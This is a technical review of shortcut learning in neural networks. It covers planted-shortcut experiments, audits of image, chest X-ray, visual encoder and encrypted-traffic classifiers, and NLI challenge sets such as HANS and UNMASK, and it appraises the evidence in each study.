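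Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above every photograph of a car and a 1 above every photograph of a truck. Four kinds of convolutional network classified these pairs perfectly using only the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell the vehicles apart without the digits.

In another test, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of the other features, now with seven stripes, still predicted it perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, but the result didn't change. A shortcut can therefore lower average accuracy too, and someone using an ordinary test set would notice this only if they knew that 100% was possible.

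Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a less extreme version of the same effect. They made 100,000 images from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colors, and trained two convolutional networks on tasks where two of these properties always went together. They fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal activations to see which properties the classifier could recover. Color was the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture, and the order was the same in untrained networks. Training sometimes made the weaker cue harder to recover.

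A network can contain information that it does not use, so Hermann and Lampinen also measured use directly, on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list contained a feature that a linear function could read, and the other half contained one that required an XOR computation. The XOR feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. The network was able to learn this feature, since it relied on it when the linear feature predicted the label poorly. But when the linear feature was correct 80% of the time, the network relied on the linear feature instead. One would expect this from the XOR theorem, although the theorem covers a linear feature that is almost always correct.

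### What makes a cue easy to learn

These experiments suggest ways to predict which cue a network will use. Hermann and Lampinen propose checking which cues can be recovered from an untrained network, which takes little compute. But the cue a network uses depends on how the images show each one. Hermann and Lampinen's networks relied more on shape than on texture, whereas networks trained on ImageNet usually rely more on texture.

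In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured how large a network has to be to learn each cue. Their training images showed simple objects whose color, size, shape and orientation all indicated the same one of three labels. The test images combined these properties in different ways, so the researchers could tell from each prediction which cue the network had followed. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, all relied mainly on color. When the researchers made color uninformative, the networks relied mainly on size instead.

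Scimeca and colleagues then trained versions of one network with different numbers of parameters. Learning the training labels with less than 1% error took about 1,200 parameters for color, 4,600 for size, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. This was also the order in which the convolutional network favored the cues. They suggest that networks favor simple cues because far more settings of the weights use them. To support this, they started training from altered versions of networks that relied on shape, size or orientation. The larger the alteration, the more often training ended with a network that relied on color.

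Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They made a feature more available mainly by multiplying its values by a constant. Because some use of a less reliable feature can be optimal, they compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. Linear models used the features in nearly optimal proportions. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer relied too much on the more available feature, and this over-reliance grew with the number of layers. With enough amplification, a less predictive feature could outweigh one that was right 90% of the time.

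Their mathematical analysis of a very wide two-layer network gives a rule for this trade-off. If a is a feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class average from the midpoint between them, in standard deviations, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and one of 85% to a μ of 1.04. Amplifying the less accurate feature 1.24 times as much as the other would therefore make the network more sensitive to it. The rule rests on several approximations and the bias is slight, so the rule predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

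In images, a feature's availability can depend on how much area it covers. Hermann and colleagues generated images of a circle and a square whose colors both predicted the label. A ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, relied more on the larger object, even when its color was the less reliable cue. They also trained networks on images from Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. The networks still used the background more than the best classifier would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's color each improved accuracy on images where the background predicted the wrong label. This helps explain why a background that covers most of a photograph is such a common shortcut.

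### Where in the network the shortcut forms

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) investigated which layers are responsible for a shortcut. In one experiment, they blended a small handwritten digit into the corner of photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 collection. In the skewed training set, 127 of every 128 photographs had the digit that matched their class, and the rest had a random digit. In the clean training set, every digit was random. DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, misclassified 3.4% of clean test images after training on the clean set and 17.5% after training on the skewed set.

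To trace the extra errors to particular layers, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained two networks side by side on the same photographs, one on clean versions and the other on skewed versions. The networks shared some layers, which learned only from the clean images. The second network's other layers learned from the skewed images and adapted to the shared layers during training. This produced, for example, a network whose early layers had learned from clean images and whose late layers had learned from skewed ones, with training otherwise the same. The researchers also reversed which layers learned from the clean images, and repeated the procedure for backgrounds in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA.

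They divided each of four architectures into six blocks and found that no single block was responsible for all the extra errors. They distinguished two processes. "Encoding" is the part of the extra error that disappears when the early blocks learn from clean data. "Forgetting" is the part that remains when the early blocks learn from skewed data but the later ones learn from clean data. The transformer encoded the digit mostly in its second and third blocks, while all four architectures encoded gender mostly in the fifth. Forgetting was concentrated at the end of the network, with the final layer accounting for 67% to 88% of it across the three datasets when the shortcut was almost always right.

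In the digit experiment, the transformer's final layer accounted for 81% of the forgetting, meaning that training only that layer on clean data would have removed about four fifths of the extra errors. "Forgetting" is a slightly misleading name for this, because the final layer only weighs the features that earlier layers supply, and those layers had kept most of the information needed to recognize the object. A final layer trained on skewed data did almost no harm when all the layers before it were clean, so the shortcut needed both features that made the digit easy to read and a final layer that relied on them.

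In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) show that a network's features can keep a shortcut even after training meant to prevent reliance on it. They took a network trained on CelebA to minimize the loss on the worst-performing group, froze its features and trained a new final layer on the original, biased data. Worst-group accuracy was 40.7%, compared with 40.0% for features from standard training. A separate classifier could recover gender, the shortcut, from the frozen features 92.5% of the time.

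The location of a shortcut also varies too much for one layer-by-layer remedy to work everywhere. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiments, the dataset explained 46% of the variation in where networks encoded the shortcut, and the architecture explained 26%. The optimizer and the strength of the correlation mattered more for forgetting.

### Architecture, pretraining and size

This table compares architectures from the same experiments. It gives their error rates on clean test images after training on clean data and after training on data where the shortcut almost always predicted the correct label.

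| Network | Digit in the corner | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 1.9% → 11.6% | 0.8% → 10.9% | 5.8% → 20.8% |
| DeiT-Ti | 3.4% → 17.5% | 2.0% → 19.9% | 5.8% → 20.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.3% → 25.3% | 2.1% → 18.2% | 5.9% → 19.4% |
| VGG-11 | 7.2% → 52.4% | 2.5% → 25.3% | 6.0% → 21.3% |

Architecture made a large difference for the planted shortcuts but very little for gender in CelebA. ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, did best on the planted shortcuts, so the transformer design does not seem to offer special protection. But the four networks also differ in size and general quality, and it is impossible to tell from the table how much each factor matters.

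All four networks started from weights trained on ImageNet and learned the shortcuts anyway. Hermann and colleagues also found that the background influenced networks pretrained on ImageNet. Much broader pretraining does not reliably solve the problem either. *SpurLens* (2025) asked models that process both images and text whether Waterbirds images contained a waterbird, without training them on the dataset. Every model tested was noticeably less accurate when the background did not fit the bird. The models must have learned the association in earlier training, although *SpurLens* cautions that the pasted images look artificial, which may itself cause errors.

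The effect of network size is harder to isolate, and the results do not support a general rule that larger networks are either more or less prone to shortcuts. Greater depth increased the bias in Hermann and colleagues' small networks, but ConvNeXt-T, the largest network in the table, was the least affected by the planted shortcuts. The results on overparameterization also conflict.

The effect of a shortcut also depends on whether the model predicts a category or a quantity. In *Shortcut to Nowhere*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted the same background colors in two tasks, naming a digit and estimating the angle of a rotated "2". When the color was misleading, the digit classifier tended to get either nearly all or almost none of the images with a given digit and color right. Errors in the estimated angle grew gradually with the distance from the angles usually paired with that color.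 Counting failures by group therefore suits classifiers much better than models that predict a quantity.

### What planting a shortcut can establish

Planting a shortcut lets researchers show cause and effect. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, swapping the background of an UrbanCars image while keeping the car and the object the same changed the standard network's prediction 22.9% of the time, so the background must have caused those changes. Tsoy and Konstantinov could similarly attribute the extra errors to the skew, because nothing else in the training differed.

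The size of such an effect is weak evidence about natural shortcuts, because it depends on how strong a correlation the experimenter plants. The transformer's error rate was 19.9% when Tsoy and Konstantinov skewed 127 of every 128 Waterbirds images, and 9.4% when they skewed 15 of every 16. The 95% correlations in Waterbirds and UrbanCars are also design choices, not estimates of how often birds or cars appear in particular places.

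Planted cues may also be unusually easy to separate from the rest of the image. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that demonstrations of simplicity bias use partly artificial datasets because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that real spurious features are simple.

Even a carefully designed dataset can contain cues that its designers missed. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But these three cues together could not account for the networks' perfect accuracy on faces where all three agreed, which suggests that the networks also used something in the photographs that nobody had labeled.

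## Audits of classifiers trained on natural images, medical scans and signals

In these audits, the auditor starts with a trained model and ordinary data, with no planted shortcuts, and has to work out which cues the model relies on. The auditor needs separate evidence that a suspicious cue is present in the data, that the model's predictions depend on it, and that accuracy falls where the cue no longer accompanies the label. Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, but as *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) points out, this does not prove that a diagnostic model uses that information.

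### A tag in the corner of the photograph

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. They were a deep network first trained on ImageNet and a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes small patches of the image and applies a linear classifier to the summary. The two did almost equally well on horses, with average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks images containing the object above the rest) of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older design. The older design was far behind on other animals, with 48% to the network's 61% on cows and 42% to the network's 76% on dogs.

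Relevance maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, showed that much of the older classifier's success with horses came from the lower left corner of the image. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag at the bottom, which users of the benchmark had overlooked for almost a decade. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the older classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the deep network's prediction hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier labeled it a horse.

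These edits change only the tag, so they are strong evidence that the classifier uses it. They do not measure how much accuracy the classifier would lose on photographs from elsewhere. The tag can't account for the classifier's whole score, since four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. Many of the untagged photographs came from riding competitions, and the classifier also relied on the hurdles.

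The deep network also used a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding added to the photographs. Preprocessing made the photographs square by repeating their border pixels, which gave many pictures of aeroplanes a strip of plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this shortcut when they inspected relevance maps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only with SpRAy, their method for sorting the maps into clusters.

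### Which hospital took the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, and guessing scores 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training sources and 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana.

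A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image helped but weren't necessary. In a sample of NIH X-rays divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. The hospital also predicted the diagnosis well, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with only 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

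It is less clear that the pneumonia network used this clue. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, well below the 0.931 for the two together, as one would expect if it relied partly on the hospital. But a network trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned that the hospitals differ, and it also did better on the combined X-rays (0.862) than at either hospital (0.802 and 0.717), perhaps because Mount Sinai's patients looked sicker.

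In a second experiment, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, new X-rays from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
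| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The AUC on the combined X-rays rose regardless of which hospital had more of the pneumonia cases, so the networks must have learned to use the hospital as a cue. The evidence of harm in Indiana is weaker, because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the two AUCs, 0.641 and 0.732, overlap.

Much of the original network's fall, from 0.931 at the training hospitals to 0.815 in Indiana, comes from the first score being inflated. The network was trained on both sources and did at least as well in Indiana as networks trained on only one, which scored 0.725 and 0.756 there.

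A classifier could still rely on shortcuts if it were used only in the hospital where it was trained. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient X-rays from emergency X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues discovered only afterward that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

### COVID-19 detectors

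Early in the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector using 408 positive X-rays, most of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the detector lost half of its predictive performance. Even though the positive and negative Spanish X-rays came from the same region, detectors trained on them also did much worse on the first dataset.

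To test whether the detectors relied on particular cues, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers that label left and right between a COVID-19-positive X-ray and a negative one. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Each change was larger than those from at least 99% of 1,000 random swaps of patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually were in the positive X-rays, also raised the predicted odds.

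They then looked for other explanations for the lost performance. Simpler models did not transfer better. The loss also persisted when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so patients who had tested positive but had clear lungs did not fully explain it.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from signs of the disease. This seems likely, but it depends on attributing the whole drop in performance on the external test to shortcuts, and on the possibility that some of the remaining performance came from shortcuts that work in both datasets. The patient's position in the image differed between positive and negative X-rays in both datasets, and networks could also recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in X-rays from new hospitals. A detector that relied on such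 cues could do well in an external test without detecting the disease.

Developers can also audit the data before training a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that each detect one kind of difference between positive and negative X-rays. It found usable differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing all the X-rays the way future users will. Where that is impossible, developers can try to correct the model, and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares methods for doing so.

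### Chest drains in patients already treated

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist on the team noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases the network missed had no drain. He labeled the drains in the test set and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. It therefore did worse on the patients who need the diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

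This comparison is weaker evidence that the classifier uses the drain than the edited horse photographs were for their shortcut, because it is between different patients rather than the same X-ray with and without its drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that the cases with drains also had more reliable labels. An untreated collapse may also be smaller and harder to see. Testing at another hospital might not reveal the problem, since doctors use drains everywhere. Zech and colleagues had warned that a model could generalize well for this reason and still be of little clinical use.

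Six newer models that combine images with text also all did better on X-rays with drains, according to earlier work cited in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026). Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal features of one of the six, MedCLIP, and obtained an AUC of 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without.

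The smaller gap does not show that MedCLIP relies less on drains. Pedersen and colleagues also divided the X-rays without pneumothorax by drain status, so each group supposedly contained only X-rays with a drain or only X-rays without one. A model that looked only for drains would score 0.5 in both groups, leaving no gap. The drain labels are also doubtful. For patients without pneumothorax, they came from another network, which reported a drain in 46% of the X-rays. When the researchers looked at five images themselves, three showed a drain that the label had missed.

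Evidence on products in clinical use is less direct. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, a study of one product in several centers across two countries, found that performance varied between centers and recommended local testing before routine use. Shortcuts could cause such variation, but so could differences in patients or equipment. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists chest tubes among the known causes of false alarms in AI systems that detect pneumothorax. A model that relied on chest tubes as a shortcut would make this mistake, but the list also includes skin folds and rib edges, so the systems may just be mistaking one thin line for another.

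### Encoders that recognize the camera

A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers for other models to use. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether these numbers contain information about the camera that took the image. They took photographs from the website Flickr and masked the central 95% of each, which left too little for encoders to recognize the subject. They trained a linear classifier on the output of each of 47 encoders to identify which of nine manufacturers had made the camera. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every encoder trained to match images to captions, and more than 30% of the time with some of them.

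In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how much traces of image processing interfere with recognition. They gave each test image the label of the training images most similar to it according to the encoder. In one condition, only training images of the correct class had the same JPEG compression as the test image; in the other, only those of the incorrect classes did. An encoder unaffected by compression would be equally accurate in both conditions. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points, and by 4.2 points when the researchers varied resizing instead.

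One audit tested the effect of the camera with pairs of photographs of the same scene, one from a smartphone and one from an older digital camera. The task was to find a photograph's partner among other pictures. Success differed by 3.5 points depending on whether the other pictures came from the same type of camera as the original photograph. These tests arrange the images to be as helpful or as misleading as possible, so the effect on ordinary collections is probably smaller.

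An encoder may learn about compression because it correlates with an image's class. Stojnić and colleagues found that ImageNet's classes differ slightly in how their images were compressed, with an association of only 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. To test whether such a correlation matters, they recompressed the whole collection, gave each class its own preferred setting, and varied the share of images that used it. As the correlation grew, compression interfered more with recognition. Strong correlations also lowered accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images with the same artificial correlation. Camera settings had a similar effect in three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs from the web. Interference was greatest in the set where subject and camera settings were most closely linked.

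Distorting colors, removing color and blurring images during training reduced the ResNet-50's camera effect from 3.5 to 1.6 points and its accuracy from 78.2% to 77.3%. On sketches of the same classes, a new kind of image for a network trained on photographs, accuracy rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. Stojnić and colleagues attribute such gains to the weaker shortcut, but training without color would probably improve accuracy on sketches even if the shortcut were unchanged.

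### Addresses in encrypted traffic

Network operators use classifiers to identify the app or malware behind encrypted traffic. The content is unreadable, so the classifiers rely on packet headers, sizes and timing. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, searched 19 public datasets for header fields strongly associated with the labels. Internet addresses and port numbers ranked near the top in all three tasks they studied. These fields may identify the machines in the recording rather than the kind of traffic.

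To find out how much the fields mattered, Wang and colleagues hid them in six of the datasets. Replacing addresses and ports with zeros lowered the accuracy of NetMamba, a pretrained network, from 88.5% to 83.1% on a dataset of VPN traffic and from 39.1% to 28.7% on ransomware. In the other four datasets the drop was less than three points. Hiding the TCP window size, the amount of data a device is ready to receive, changed NetMamba's accuracy by less than two points in every dataset and raised it in three.

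A small drop in accuracy does not prove that a classifier did not use a field, because other fields may carry the same information, as the background and the object did in UrbanCars. The accuracies also come from held-out traffic in the same datasets, so they do not measure performance on a new network. Wang and colleagues found that the distribution of window sizes changed greatly between a fast, stable connection and a slow, unreliable one, so a classifier that relied on it could fail if the connection changed. They don't recommend removing every such field. The server name, for example, can be a legitimate clue to which app is running, though malware can disguise it. They conclude that whether a field is a harmful shortcut depends on where the classifier will be used.

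### Other causes of a fall in accuracy

A classifier can perform worse on new data even when it uses no shortcut and the data come from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set it was developed with and 0.67 on the other, which included patients from almost a year later. The disease, its treatment and the mix of patients could all have changed in that time.

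Labels can differ between sources as well. In the pneumonia study, the software that labeled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. Copies of training images in the test set can also inflate the first score, making an accurate second score look like a failure. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) checks for duplicates separately because contamination and distribution shift can produce similar patterns.

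Audits that compare groups by recorded attributes also miss failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image (*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, 2026). Automatic grouping can help. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal features, 17% of the cases in the cluster with more errors had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with fewer. The same method did not separate the known problem groups in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

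No one can estimate from these cases how common shortcuts are, because researchers tend to audit models they already suspect, and striking failures are easier to publish than audits that find no problem. The COVID-19 detectors were trained on data that made a shortcut almost inevitable, and the horse tag misled one of two classifiers on one of 20 classes. To produce an estimate, auditors would have to choose models before knowing anything about their weaknesses and publish the results for all of them.

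## Challenge sets for text classifiers and reward models

A challenge set is a collection of test examples, written or selected so that a suspected shortcut leads to the wrong label. Someone testing a text classifier can write these examples, whereas an auditor who suspects that a network relies on chest drains has to find X-rays without them.

Some of the best-known challenge sets test natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment because it must be true. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

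### Guessing the label from one sentence

These sentences come from the instructions for SNLI, a 2015 dataset. Crowd workers were given photo captions as premises and asked to write one hypothesis for each label. MultiNLI (MNLI) was built the same way, with premises from many kinds of text.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled 67% of SNLI's test pairs and about 53% of MNLI's. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%. Nobody can judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so the classifier must have learned the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses.

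Gururangan and colleagues call the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. To write a contradiction, workers often used a negation such as "nobody" or "never", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or reason. For entailments, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", as the instructions had. None of SNLI's five strongest clues to contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of the contradictions, so the classifier's accuracy came from many rare clues.

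Negation in MNLI later became a standard test of worst-group accuracy. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes a version in which only 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs are entailments that contain a negation word. Standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with negation.

A hypothesis-only classifier shows that the data contains a shortcut, but models given both the premise and the hypothesis might not use it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test pairs into an easy set, which their classifier had labeled correctly, and a hard set, which it had mislabeled. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on its hard ones, though the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) used a more direct test, replacing the premises with uninformative ones. RoBERTa, a widely used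 language model from 2019, then scored below chance on the hard hypotheses, so it was still relying on clues in the hypothesis.

Datasets written by language models can also contain shortcuts. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. BERT could identify 86% to 96% of the labels from the models' hypotheses alone, compared with 72% for SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, usually in hypotheses labeled as contradictions. A dataset can contain a strong shortcut like this even if nearly all its labels are correct. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of GPT-4's pairs, they agreed with 94% of the labels.

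### Word overlap and HANS

Gururangan and colleagues also noticed that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models had learned to treat this word overlap as a sign of entailment. They defined three versions of the shortcut and counted the MNLI training pairs that fit or contradict each one. The counts for the broadest version, lexical overlap, include those for the other two.

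| Shortcut | Assumes that a premise entails | Example where it fails | MNLI pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 |

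The 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a second shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever only the premise has a negation. That leaves 128 exceptions among 392,702 training pairs.

McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a challenge set of 30,000 pairs generated from 30 sentence templates. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but only half of the pairs are entailments. They tested BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI. The models classified nearly all the entailments correctly but, in most cases, fewer than 10% of the non-entailments. BERT scored 84% on MNLI but 0% on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

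BERT does well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data, which rarely required this ability. The model's design also mattered. One of the three older models, which received each sentence's grammatical structure as part of its input, did somewhat better than the other two on the subsequence and constituent pairs.

### Current language models on these tests

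Today's models are far stronger than those in these early studies and no longer fail almost completely on HANS. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) reports HANS scores of 76.2% for Qwen3-235B, 73.7% for Gemma 3 27B and 65.5% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the 50% a model would score by labeling every pair an entailment. Three solved examples in the prompt raised the three models' scores by about three to four points. All three models answered without step-by-step reasoning, so the scores probably understate what the strongest current models can do.

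In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found almost no HANS examples in the training data of two Llama-style models, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the improvement. They also examined 40 MNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B had labeled "incorrectly" and found that the right label was open to some interpretation in every case. The best models' remaining errors on MNLI may therefore come more from ambiguous labels than from shortcuts.

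Sun and colleagues argue that several weak shortcuts together can still mislead the best models. They wrote pairs with five features that each make GPT-5.1 more likely to answer "entailment", including high word overlap and a hedging word such as "might". With reasoning on, GPT-5.1 scored 57.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 63.4%.

Much of the apparent failure in these low scores could come from a reasonable reading of a pronoun. In a third of the pairs, the premise describes someone with a unisex name, such as Alex, and the hypothesis calls the person "he". These pairs are labeled "neutral" only because Alex could be a woman. Anyone who assumes that "he" refers to Alex will get all of them wrong and cannot score above 67%.

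Shortcuts remain a problem when developers fine-tune a small language model as a classifier on skewed data. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, put negative movie reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training reviews followed this rule, Llama 3.2 1B scored 49.0% on unaltered reviews, no better than guessing, compared with 93.2% when trained without the shortcut. Gemma 3 1B fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. A word-overlap shortcut in MNLI did less damage. Llama scored 95.8% on pairs where overlap matched the label and 81.1% on a balanced set. Each result comes from a single training run.

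Ordinary NLI data can have a similar effect. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that verbs and other predicates in entailed hypotheses tend to be more common than those in their premises. Language models already relied on this pattern to some extent, and they relied on it more after fine-tuning on NLI data. The fine-tuned models did poorly on pairs where word frequency pointed to the wrong answer.

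### UNMASK: testing whether a model uses a correlation

Gururangan and McCoy had to guess which shortcuts to look for. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use language models to propose the candidates and then test whether a classifier relies on them. Their method has four main steps:

1. **Proposing features.** GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, for example by checking whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. On 5,000 MNLI pairs it made 625 suggestions, of which 172 remained after the method had removed duplicates and faulty code.
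2. **Testing the correlation.** The method keeps a feature only if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. The ten highest-scoring features go forward.
3. **Screening the classifier.** The method takes examples where a feature is present but its associated label is wrong. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often than it does when the feature is absent.
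4. **Removing the feature.** GPT-4o edits examples to remove the feature without changing the correct label. The code from the first step confirms that the feature is gone, and a second language model labels the edited pair without being told the answer. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than three points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier uses the feature.

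The ten MNLI features included three kinds of word overlap, several patterns of negation, and hypotheses much longer than their premises. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Removing word overlap had the largest effect on BERT, lowering its probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points.

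The feature with the strongest correlation failed the test on both models. It occurs when the premise has a word like "always" and the hypothesis has a word like "never". Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model may not use a strong correlation. That is true in general, but this case is weak evidence for it. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, almost as much as for ordinary negation, and the test had only 27 examples, too few to detect an effect of that size reliably. RoBERTa's results are better evidence. For one negation pattern that BERT used, RoBERTa's predictions barely changed on average across 78 edited pairs.

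A human reviewer found that 5 of 50 edited NLI pairs no longer fit their original label, although all five were borderline. If the edits did change the correct label in 10% of pairs, even a perfect classifier's probability for the old label would fall by about 10 points. The edits also often remove several features at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for any one of them.

As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to two sets of movie reviews. The method found strong correlations between sentiment and words such as "excellent" and "terrible", but BERT did not depend on any of the 13 features that had enough examples to test. Removing one set of words changed BERT's predictions by less than a point on average, because other words in a review express the same opinion.

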